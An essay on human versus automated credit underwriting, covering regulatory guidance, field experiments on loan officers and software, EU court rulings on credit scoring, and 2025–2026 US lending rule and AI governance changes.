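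Under the guidance, validation has three parts. The bank first examines whether the model's theory, data and assumptions make sense. It then monitors the model in use, for example by checking the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. Finally, it compares predictions with outcomes on data the developers did not use. A bank should review each model at least once a year and test it under unusual conditions.

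Some of this addressed failures in the crisis. The two agencies warned that a credit model could lead to costly decisions if it did not reflect changes in underwriting, as happened when subprime lenders stopped collecting soft information. They also asked for early-warning measures, because a mortgage model's predictions take years to check. Tracking early delinquencies might have helped. The CFPB calculated that 1.7 percent of mortgages made from 2000 to 2004 were at least 60 days late within a year, compared with 5.4 percent of those made in 2006. But the increase for 2006 loans would have shown up only during 2007, after lenders had made most of the bad loans.

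The guidance deals with individual decisions mainly through overrides. In 1997 the OCC had worried that too many overrides could undermine a model. In 2011 the agencies treated them more as evidence about the model. The bank may need to revise or rebuild the model if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results. If borrowers whom loan officers approve despite scores below the cutoff keep defaulting less often than the model predicts, the bank should find out what the officers noticed and add it to the model.

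That is sensible when the officers relied on something the bank can record. If they relied on an impression from a conversation, the bank would have to change how it collects information before it could add that impression to the model. The guidance does not recommend that the bank have people decide such cases.

The agencies also doubted that a model's users would challenge it impartially. A loan officer who earns a commission on each loan will complain about a model that refuses too many customers, but is less likely to complain about one that accepts too many. Independent validation corrects for this bias by comparing results across all loans.

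The guidance covered only banks that the two agencies supervised, and later those under the FDIC. It did not cover independent mortgage companies, or Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had their own regulator. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring the same day.

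### Buybacks and data verified by machine

After the crisis, the most immediate pressure on many lenders came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When loans defaulted, the two companies searched the files for broken representations and warranties and demanded that lenders buy the loans back. In January 2013, Bank of America agreed to pay Fannie Mae $3.6 billion and to buy back loans for another $6.75 billion, many of them made by Countrywide.

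A lender could now lose an entire loan over a missing document, so lenders checked files more thoroughly and took longer to process them. They did not generally blame the ability-to-repay rule for delays. In the CFPB's survey, 31 lenders said the rule had led them to require more proof of income, but only three mentioned longer closing times.

Most of this extra work went into proving that the facts in the file were correct. Fear of a buyback also gave lenders another reason not to approve applicants the software had referred.

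In September 2012, the companies' regulator announced limits on these demands. For loans the companies bought from January 2013 onward, lenders would be released from most underwriting warranties after the borrower made 36 monthly payments on time, with exceptions such as fraud. The reasoning was that a borrower who defaults after three years of regular payments has probably had a misfortune no underwriter could have foreseen.

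Fannie Mae went further in October 2016 with a program called Day 1 Certainty. The lender enters the borrower's income, and Desktop Underwriter compares it with data from an approved vendor, such as Equifax's payroll database, The Work Number. Timothy Mayopoulos, Fannie Mae's chief executive, promised lenders that if the software validated the income, the company would never make them buy back the loan over an error in that figure. In December, the company extended the service to employment and assets (Fannie Mae, 2016). "It validates right there and they are good to go," a spokesman said of the software in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Assures Loan Quality with 'Day 1 Certainty'* (2016).

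The program gave lenders a financial reason to replace an employee's check with the automated one, even if both were equally accurate. If an employee examined the couple's pay stubs and missed a forgery, the lender could still have to buy back the loan. But if Desktop Underwriter matched their income to the payroll database and the database was wrong, Fannie Mae took the loss.

There are good arguments for this arrangement. Fannie Mae chose the vendors and could compare their error rates across many lenders, which no single lender could do. A payroll database would also have caught many of the exaggerated incomes of 2006, and a processor whose bonus depended on speed could not have changed the result. But the database holds only what employers report, so it helps little with self-employed borrowers and cannot show that an employer is about to close. Once the income is validated, the lender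 also has less reason to look further if something else in the file seems odd.

If the new rules had applied to Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane, the company's Full Spectrum division could not have made stated-income loans without third-party records, and borrowers could have sued if it ignored their ability to repay. A bank using CLUES would have needed independent staff to validate it. But once CLUES accepted a loan, the division could still have closed it without showing the file to an underwriter, except for some riskier loans that required manual review under a federal rule.

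## 2013 to 2025: experiments on what human reviewers add

After the mortgage crisis, regulators mostly let lenders keep relying on software, although little good evidence showed what lenders lost by taking underwriters out of individual decisions. Freddie Mac's 1990s comparison covered a single batch of loans that a lender had already approved. Better evidence came from policy changes and from experiments in which chance determined whether a person or a model handled a loan. In ordinary times, software usually did at least as well as people. People did better when they had information the model lacked and no reason to misuse their discretion, and possibly also when the economy changed suddenly.

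### A federal requirement for manual underwriting

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against default, mainly on loans to people with small down payments and lower credit scores. Lenders run these applications through TOTAL, the FHA's statistical scorecard. In April 2013, the FHA began requiring manual underwriting for borrowers who had both a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43 percent, even if TOTAL had accepted them. It dropped the requirement in 2016.

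Suppose the invented couple have a credit score of 610 and a student loan that brings their debt payments to 46 percent of their income. Under the 2013 rule, an underwriter had to document strengths that justified the loan. The couple could avoid this by choosing a cheaper house that lowered their housing payment from $900 to $805 a month and their ratio to 43 percent. If enough borrowers do this, or if lenders turn away people above 43 percent, loans cluster at that ratio and become scarce just above it.

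Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) used this bunching in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* to estimate the effect of relying more on the software. Lending to the affected borrowers grew substantially, with little change in the risk of default. In another version of the paper, Gao and colleagues conclude that the results suggest a "limited role of human discretion". Lending increased more among non-Hispanic White borrowers and those with higher incomes, so the groups that usually have the hardest time getting credit did not benefit most from removing the human check.

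If underwriters had been good at spotting which of these borrowers would default, defaults should have risen noticeably once lenders no longer needed an underwriter's approval. But manual underwriting takes time and money, and some lenders may have refused these applicants without a serious review. In that case, the result shows that the requirement kept out many people who would have repaid, but says little about the judgment of underwriters who examined files carefully. House prices were also rising, which made it easier for struggling borrowers to avoid default. In March 2019, the FHA partly restored manual review by changing TOTAL to send some loans that combined several risks back to underwriters.

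In July 2017, Fannie Mae loosened Desktop Underwriter for borrowers with high debt-to-income ratios, with similar results. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, compared counties that relied on the software to different degrees. Approval rates rose by an estimated five percentage points more in a county where lenders used only Desktop Underwriter than in one where none used it. Delinquencies did not rise noticeably over the next two years, even among borrowers in places where unemployment grew most.

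Approvals rose less where there were more loan officers per applicant, and more where lenders could complete an application without human involvement. Loan officers may already have been finding ways to approve the good borrowers whom the software had rejected. They may also have been more willing to refuse the borrowers it now accepted. County averages can't separate these explanations, but both imply that the software's recommendation had less influence where more people were involved.

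### Two million car loan applications

In a more direct test, a large auto lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to the software or an underwriter with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams analyzed the results in *Rise of the Machines* (2021). About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

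Loans that people underwrote earned an average profit of 26.4 percent, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2 percent improvement. The software's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8 percent reduction. These default figures imply that more than a fifth of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so this lender's customers were much riskier than typical mortgage borrowers.

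The software's advantage varied considerably by type of loan.

| Loans | Software's advantage in profit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All loans | 2.7 |
| Lowest quarter of credit scores | 4.1 |
| Highest quarter of credit scores | 1.9 |
| Loans just below 125% of the car's value | 7.5 |

Jansen and colleagues also measured each loan's complexity by how far off a forecast of its default was likely to be. According to the 2024 published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier, more complex ones, the underwriters' results got much worse while the software's stayed fairly stable. Mortgage lenders had organized their work on the opposite assumption, leaving easy files to software and sending difficult ones to people.

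The random assignment improves greatly on Freddie Mac's test because the underwriters and the software received the same mix of applicants, including those who should have been refused. The profit figures rely partly on estimates because most of the loans had not reached the end of their terms. But the software's advantage was almost the same, 2.5 points, among the roughly 19,000 loans with complete records.

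However, the experiment measured profit per loan, while a lender cares about total profit. The underwriters charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower than the software did. A lower rate earns less on each loan but may win more customers, because dealers send the same application to several lenders. If the underwriters made enough extra loans this way, they could have earned the company more in total than the software did.

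In a conference discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, the economist Sasha Indarte (2021) wanted more evidence that applicants were randomly assigned to people or software. The best check would compare all the applicants in each group, but the researchers had characteristics only for borrowers who received loans. Indarte also questioned how far the results apply to mortgages. A borrower who needs a car to get to work may try harder to keep it than a homeowner who owes more than the house is worth, so borrowers can default on the two types of loan for different reasons.

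The underwriters also did not normally get to know the borrowers, so they had little opportunity to use what is supposed to be people's main advantage. They worked from applications that dealers sent in. The experiment therefore mostly compared how well people and software used the same recorded facts, which is the task where one would expect software to do best.

### Underwriters paid for each loan

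The software's largest advantage was where the underwriters' interests conflicted with the lender's. A car loan can exceed the value of the car, for example when the buyer still owes money on an old one. This lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125 percent of the car's value. An underwriter who kept the loan just below that threshold could offer a lower rate and had a better chance of winning the customer.

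Indarte reported that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. They approved an unusually large number of loans just under 125 percent, and these borrowers tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate eight percentage points (38 percent) lower than the underwriters' loans.

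Poor judgment alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. An underwriter who couldn't recognize risk would make mistakes at every loan size, and would have no reason to concentrate risky borrowers just below a cutoff. The $41 payment gives a clear motive. The quarterly performance pay should have discouraged this behavior, but it was evidently too small or came too late to have much effect.

Incentives could also explain some of the difference on complex loans. Jansen and colleagues attribute it partly to people's limited ability to process complicated information. Indarte pointed out that complex loans might be easier to manipulate, and suggested testing whether underwriters placed more complex loans than simple ones under the 125 percent line. If they did, the lender could have reduced the difference by changing how it paid its staff.

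Paying loan officers for volume can also make them ignore what they know. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) cites Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), who found that rewarding officers for finding new loans led them to disregard soft information and rely more on hard information. The loans then performed worse. The lender then pays for human judgment but gets decisions that software could have made more cheaply. Countrywide's bonuses for loan processors had created much the same problem.

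### A slider for disagreeing with the model

Costello and colleagues tested whether people could improve on a model if they could disagree with it more easily. They studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers used the Credit2B platform, which ran a neural network on payment records, financial statements and other data. For each customer, the model produced a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could not have investigated them all.

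Many suppliers restricted how far employees could depart from the recommended credit limit, and most used Credit2B's report in the paperwork for approving credit. On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. It instructed employees to use the slider to apply their expertise and private information. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so the new limit still satisfied the paperwork requirement. The slider therefore made it easier to disagree with the recommendation but changed neither the model nor what employees knew.

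The gap between actual lending and the model's recommendation grew 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, their late-payment rate fell 13 percent more than the other suppliers' rate, and they sent fewer unpaid bills to collection agencies.

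All of the clear improvement came from customers about whom the model had little information, namely private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies, and for private ones that did use social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Comments in the platform's files illustrate the kind of information the model lacked. One customer, for example, promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

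The slider made late payment worse among customers who bought from many suppliers. Employees may have offered these customers more credit to win their business, and orders did grow 68 percent more at the suppliers with the slider. If so, the extra late payments could have been worth accepting. The model only predicted late payment, while the staff also had to consider sales. But 68 percent is a surprisingly large effect within two months, and the order data did not show which customers placed the extra orders.

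The study has other limits. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, even on bills that customers pay quickly. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although they chose the groups based on existing theories and checked them with a separate statistical method. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model, so the experiment measured the effect of somewhat more discretion, not of human review as a whole.

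Even so, the contrast with the car loans makes sense. A supplier takes orders from its customers every month and may visit their premises, while the auto lender's underwriters mostly saw what a dealer had typed into a form. Evidence from a company that lends to small businesses is consistent with this. Its loan officers make the final decision after receiving an AI model's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

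The instructions reviewers receive may matter too. *The Power of Disagreement*, by information systems researcher Tian Lu and colleagues, reports a field experiment with loan officers. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI model's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

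### Overrides and race

Examiners worried about overrides because employees might make exceptions more readily for White applicants. Since 2018, larger mortgage lenders have had to report the software's recommendation along with their own decision, so researchers can look for this pattern across most of the market. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through Desktop Underwriter, Loan Product Advisor or TOTAL, none of which may consider race or neighborhood.

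Lenders refused 10 percent of these applications, the software did not accept 6 percent, and the two disagreed on 9 percent. These rounded figures imply that lenders refused about 6.5 percent of all applicants despite a favorable recommendation and approved about 2.5 percent despite an unfavorable one. Lenders therefore approved perhaps two in five of the applicants the software had not accepted.

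That is more human influence than one might expect after two decades of automation, but it overstates how often underwriters disagreed with the model about credit risk. Even when the model accepts an application, the lender may refuse it because the appraisal is too low or the borrower's income can't be verified. The records also exclude applications that borrowers withdrew or never completed, and some borrowers may have given up after an unfavorable recommendation.

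Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants. The software recommended against 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of White applicants, so if lenders had always followed it, the gap would still have been about nine percentage points. The table shows how much of the difference in refusals remained after Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for the software's recommendation and other facts about the application.

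| Refusal rate compared with White applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +9.1 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| Same software recommendation | +4.3 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Same recommendation, and similar credit score, debts, down payment, income and lender | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The remaining differences appeared in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom the software had accepted, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it had not. One would expect this pattern from biased exceptions, but it could also come from facts missing from the records, such as an applicant's savings.

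Bhutta and colleagues found good evidence that such facts mattered. Among applicants who looked the same in the records, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to accept Black applicants than White ones. The software could not consider race, so it must have been responding to something the researchers could not see. Lenders often add their own stricter requirements, known as overlays, which could have the same effect.

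To test this, the researchers ranked lenders by how often they refused White applicants with similar records. Among the strictest third, Black applicants were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be refused than similar White applicants, compared with 0.7 points among the least strict third. Borrowers with government-backed loans from the stricter lenders also fell behind on payments less often in the first year, even after adjusting for credit scores, debts and down payments, so those lenders' extra requirements seem to have screened out some real risk. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the one-to-two-point gaps overstate unequal treatment.

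That conclusion is plausible, but the test does not rule out bias. A lender with stricter standards also leaves its staff more decisions about who meets them, and staff could make those decisions unfairly. The loan-performance data did not identify borrowers by race, so they can't show whether this happened. Even a gap of two percentage points would mean about 13,500 more refusals among the 676,000 Black applicants in the sample.

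The gap was still much smaller than the eight percentage points that a well-known study had found for Black and Hispanic applicants in Boston in the early 1990s. Software may have helped narrow it, but fair-lending enforcement also changed over those years. Automation was not enough to close the gap, since the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 percentage points larger at lenders with highly automated, online application processes than at other lenders.

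People can also influence an application before or after the software assesses it. An employee who gives one applicant less help with documents can affect the outcome without overriding a recommendation. Lenders often attributed the additional refusals of minority applicants to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In a separate survey of mortgage borrowers, Black borrowers were more likely than similar White borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork.

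### Car loans during the pandemic

Some large lenders still pay people to review loans, which is surprising if software is more profitable. Among auto lenders, Ford Credit and Capital One rely almost entirely on automated underwriting, while Nissan's finance company has people underwrite more than half of its loans. Khoei (2025) found in *When Models Fail* that these differences barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Some lenders may keep underwriters to work with dealers or handle complicated deals, but Khoei's main explanation is that underwriters are useful when economic conditions no longer resemble the models' training data.

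Khoei used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test, studying nearly 180,000 loans from Nissan and Volkswagen. Both companies' use of automated decisions jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, for example, a borrower just above 720 was 16 percentage points more likely to receive an automated decision than one just below. Borrowers on either side should otherwise be very similar, so a difference in their repayment could show the effect of automation.

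Khoei found no significant difference in default between automated and human decisions before the pandemic. This fits the earlier experiment, in which people did about as well as software on safer loans. After the pandemic began, the automated loans did worse. Khoei estimates that their risk of default rose by 3.6 percentage points within one year and 14.3 points within three, relative to human-underwritten loans.

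Those estimates are too large to take literally as a typical effect, because only 2.7 percent of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. To estimate the effect of automation, Khoei divides the difference in defaults at a cutoff by the change in the chance of an automated decision, which averaged only about 8.5 percentage points. A one-point difference in defaults between borrowers on either side of the cutoff therefore becomes an estimated effect of about 12 points. Any other change in how the two lenders treated borrowers at those scores would be magnified in the same way.

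A broader comparison supports the direction of the result. After the pandemic began, loans from fully automated lenders deteriorated relative to loans from lenders that used both people and software. The difference was concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes, lower credit scores and smaller down payments. Lenders that choose full automation may differ in other ways, which weakens this comparison, but it does not depend on a few cutoffs.

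Khoei also found a plausible reason for the difference. Compared with automated loans, those approved by people became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value. Underwriters seem to have responded to the uncertainty by limiting how much the lender could lose. They may also have anticipated layoffs in industries that were shutting down, or discounted credit scores that looked healthy only because other lenders had let borrowers postpone payments. Khoei had no records of the underwriters' reasoning, so these last two explanations are guesses.

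### Average accuracy and shared failures

The evidence favors human review in fairly narrow circumstances. Reviewers should get cases where they can find information the model lacks, such as a loan to a company with few public records. Their pay should not depend on approving the loan, and they should be able to disagree with the model without much extra paperwork. Sending them every difficult case is a poor substitute for selecting cases this way, because a case can be difficult for a person and a model for the same reasons. A lender should also check reviewers' overrides separately for each type of customer, since a reviewer who improves decisions about one type may make them worse for another.

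An average improvement in accuracy can also hide a larger risk. Suppose that underwriters' loans default at a rate of 6 percent every year, while a model's loans default at 5 percent in nine years out of ten and at 12 percent in the tenth, when conditions change. The model's average is 5.7 percent, which is lower than the underwriters'. But if a lender cannot survive a default rate above 10 percent, the model will eventually bankrupt it. If many lenders use the same model, as mortgage lenders do, they could all get into trouble in the same year.

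None of the randomized experiments could detect a risk like this. The auto lender's 140,000 loans are a very large sample for comparing underwriters with software in normal conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens in a severe recession, because they all came from the same lender over the same few years. The pandemic is one example of a sudden change, but government aid made it unusual.

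Human review does not always protect against shared mistakes either, such as the belief before 2008 that house prices would keep rising. Reviewers are more likely to help when they can see a change in the cases they handle, for example when applicants' employers begin to close.

Human reviewers also have to be available when a model fails. In Khoei's data, lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved only a modest share of additional loans to human review during the pandemic. Khoei attributes this to existing underwriters being unable to take on many more files and lenders being unable to hire and train new ones quickly. A lender that wants people to step in when its model fails therefore has to keep them employed and reviewing loans during the years when the model performs just as well without them.

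## 2023 to December 2026: scores that count as decisions, and AI agents in lending

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a company that calculates a credit score can itself be making an automated decision about a loan if the bank's staff, who formally approve or refuse the loan, almost always follow the score. US law still puts most of the responsibility on the lender. US lenders have begun using AI for tasks such as collecting and checking the facts in a loan file, which people still did after Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector took over the credit judgment.

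### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on the past behavior of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court documents, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

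SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse in October 2018. When the authority declined to act, she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the law.

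The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU found that SCHUFA's score counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score met all three of the article's conditions. The first is that there is a "decision", a word the GDPR does not define and the CJEU read broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, a significant effect on the person, the CJEU relied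 on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan "in almost all cases".

### Why a person at the bank did not settle the matter

SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. But the CJEU asked whether SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, not whether the bank had handled the whole application automatically. What the bank's staff did mattered only in determining how much the score affected the applicant. If they refused nearly everyone with a low score, it made no difference that a person had signed the refusals.

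The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in applicants' protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. US mortgage lenders had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had to explain refusals that began with a "caution" from Loan Prospector, whose rules were secret.

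A bank can make many decisions of its own and still draw strongly on a score. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, and 200 have scores it considers too low. It refuses 195 of those 200, and it refuses 240 of the other 800 for reasons of its own, such as unstable income. The bank's staff have real influence over the 800, but the score almost always determines the result for the 200.

This is close to using the override rate to identify who or what in effect makes the decision, but the CJEU did not need to know why the bank's staff followed the score, since the effect on the applicant is the same whatever the reason. A bank also can't avoid the ruling by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the score implies, because the reviewer would have to change a substantial number of outcomes.

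It is unclear how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as a decision. The CJEU set no percentage, and the German court gave no figure for "almost all cases". US mortgage lenders are outside the GDPR, but in the data from Bhutta and colleagues they approved perhaps two in five of the applicants whom the software had not accepted. By the CJEU's standard, the software would probably not have been making the decision across that market, though it might have been at a lender that refused nearly everyone the software referred.

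The ruling does not ban credit scoring. A company may make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Germany had a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, because the law regulated how companies used scores and not how they produced them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

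The right to human intervention is a limited form of case-level oversight because the reviewer sees only the cases of people who object, usually after the refusal.

### An explanation that an applicant can use

A second case dealt with what these explanations must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an article on a European consumer law blog, her credit score was good.

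On February 27, 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Case C‑203/22* that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted by the privacy blog datenschutz notizen). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which a complicated formula would not do. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

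The neighbor from the first section scored 110 on the invented scorecard, where the cutoff was 120. A US refusal notice would give the late payment as the main reason, because it lost the neighbor the most points. But the neighbor can't undo a late payment. An explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would be equally correct, and it could give the neighbor something to act on by saying that using less than half of the available credit card limits would have added 10 points and led to an approval.

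This kind of explanation is harder to give with a more complex model. On a scorecard, lower card use is worth the same 10 points to everyone, but in a neural network its effect can depend on the applicant's income, debts and everything else in the file. The company has to run the model again with altered facts, and if it finds several changes that would each lead to approval, it has to choose which to mention.

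SCHUFA had refused to reveal its weights, saying they were trade secrets. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that makes this argument must inform a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for the systems themselves, and classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and keep logs. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November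 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

### Complex models and Regulation B in the United States

US lenders must still give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whatever kind of model they use. The CFPB wrote in 2022 that a model being too complex to explain did not excuse a lender from this duty. That was only guidance, but the duty comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it does not depend on the agency's current policy.

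The CFPB did rewrite other parts of Regulation B in 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, covers disparate impact, discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on July 21 and expressly eliminated the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* by the law firm Cooley.

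Suppose a lender's model gives many points for a long US credit history, so it rejects a large share of recent immigrants. Another formula would predict default equally well and reject fewer of them. A rejected applicant could challenge the model under the old Regulation B without showing that the lender meant to exclude anyone. The new version would require evidence of intentional discrimination, for example that the lender chose credit history as a substitute for national origin.

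Mortgage lenders have less freedom under the new rule than other lenders do. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, creditors should not abandon disparate-impact testing, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but generally not car loans or credit cards, so the rule should matter more for car loans and credit cards.

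Where the new rule does apply, it probably gives lenders another reason to follow their models. Disparate impact was the main legal argument against a biased formula that a lender applied equally to everyone, so the CFPB has reduced the legal risk of using a model. It has not reduced the risk of overriding one, because an applicant can still challenge an individual exception as disparate treatment.

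On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The plaintiffs want to restore all three protections and argue that discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-enhanced financial products, according to a press release from one of the organizations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB says its amendments clarify what the statute requires.

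### The end of the 620 minimum

In 1995, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae told underwriters to be cautious with credit scores below 620. Fannie Mae later made 620 a minimum, including for loans that went through Desktop Underwriter. It removed that minimum for loan files created in the software on or after November 16, 2025, as it confirmed in its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). For applications with more than one borrower, the old rule had used the average of their median scores.

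Fannie Mae replaced the minimum score with a "minimum credit risk standard" based on Desktop Underwriter's own evaluation of the borrower's credit, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Suppose a borrower has a score of 610, a 30 percent down payment and a year of savings. Under the old rule, the score alone made the loan ineligible, even if Desktop Underwriter rated the overall risk acceptable. Now the loan can be eligible if the borrower's credit also meets the new standard.

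Fannie Mae's new standard is a more sensible way to judge risk than a fixed minimum score of 620, since the risk of default does not jump at that score. But the minimum was public, so a borrower with a score of 600 knew they needed 20 more points to meet it. Fannie Mae lists the factors behind the new standard but has published no number to replace 620, so the borrower now has to apply to find out whether they qualify.

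The change may have little practical effect. Bill Pulte, who directs the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, called it a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. Most borrowers with scores below 620 have other weaknesses on their credit records, and the software may still reject them. WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac had already made a similar change.

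Fannie Mae still sets minimum scores for manually underwritten loans. Its list of *Selling Policy Communications* includes a letter of November 4, 2026, that revises these minimums for loans it buys on or after February 22, 2027. Because the minimums bind only human underwriters, the software can accept a lower score when the rest of the application is strong. In the 1990s, underwriters were the ones who could make exceptions to a cutoff. Fannie Mae may have a good reason to give the software more latitude, because it can test one model on millions of loans but can't measure the judgment of every underwriter at every lender.

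The FICO score has also lost its special position. In September 2026, Fannie Mae allowed all its lenders to use VantageScore 4.0, a competing score (*VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026), and in November it extended this to manual underwriting. A single cutoff is harder to justify when lenders can choose between scores, because the same number may not represent the same risk on both.

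### Who pays when the facts are wrong

On the day it confirmed the end of the 620 minimum, Fannie Mae also expanded the protection it gives lenders that use its software. Suppose the invented couple take out a car loan just before closing without telling their lender, and the new $300 monthly payment raises their debt payments from 37 to 46 percent of their income. If Desktop Underwriter has approved the loan and issued a message granting relief, Fannie Mae will not enforce the lender's warranties over this debt. A lender that discovers the debt after closing does not have to reassess whether the loan was eligible for sale. The lender must still look for undisclosed debts before closing, and the relief does not cover a hidden second mortgage.

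Lenders bear more of the risk when they use their own AI. Freddie Mac announced rules for this in *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), which took effect on March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae followed with *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), published on April 8 and updated on October 21. Its requirements took effect on August 6 and also cover AI used by a lender's vendors and subcontractors, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026).

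In the April version, Fannie Mae required lenders to have written policies for developing, using and maintaining AI, and to name someone to review the policies at least once a year. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must promptly disclose what types of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Freddie Mac is stricter. According to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, Freddie Mac requires internal and external audits, monitoring for bias and declining performance, and senior management's approval of AI policies. It also requires "segregation of duties", which normally means that whoever does a job does not also check it.

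Almost all of this is system-level oversight. Under the April letter, lenders decide in their own policies whether a person must check each AI output and which tasks, if any, AI may not do. Those policies must reflect how much risk the lender is willing to take.

Cooley also notes that lenders must compensate Freddie Mac for any losses or liability arising from their use of AI. If a lender's own AI misreads a pay stub, the lender may have to buy the loan back or cover the loan purchaser's loss. But when Desktop Underwriter validates an income from a faulty payroll database, Fannie Mae takes the loss. A lender therefore has good reason to let systems like Desktop Underwriter work alone and to have employees check the work of its own AI.

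In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU placed duties on the outside supplier whose output effectively determined the result. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, hold the lender responsible for its suppliers' AI, whether or not the lender can see how it works.

### AI agents in the mortgage office

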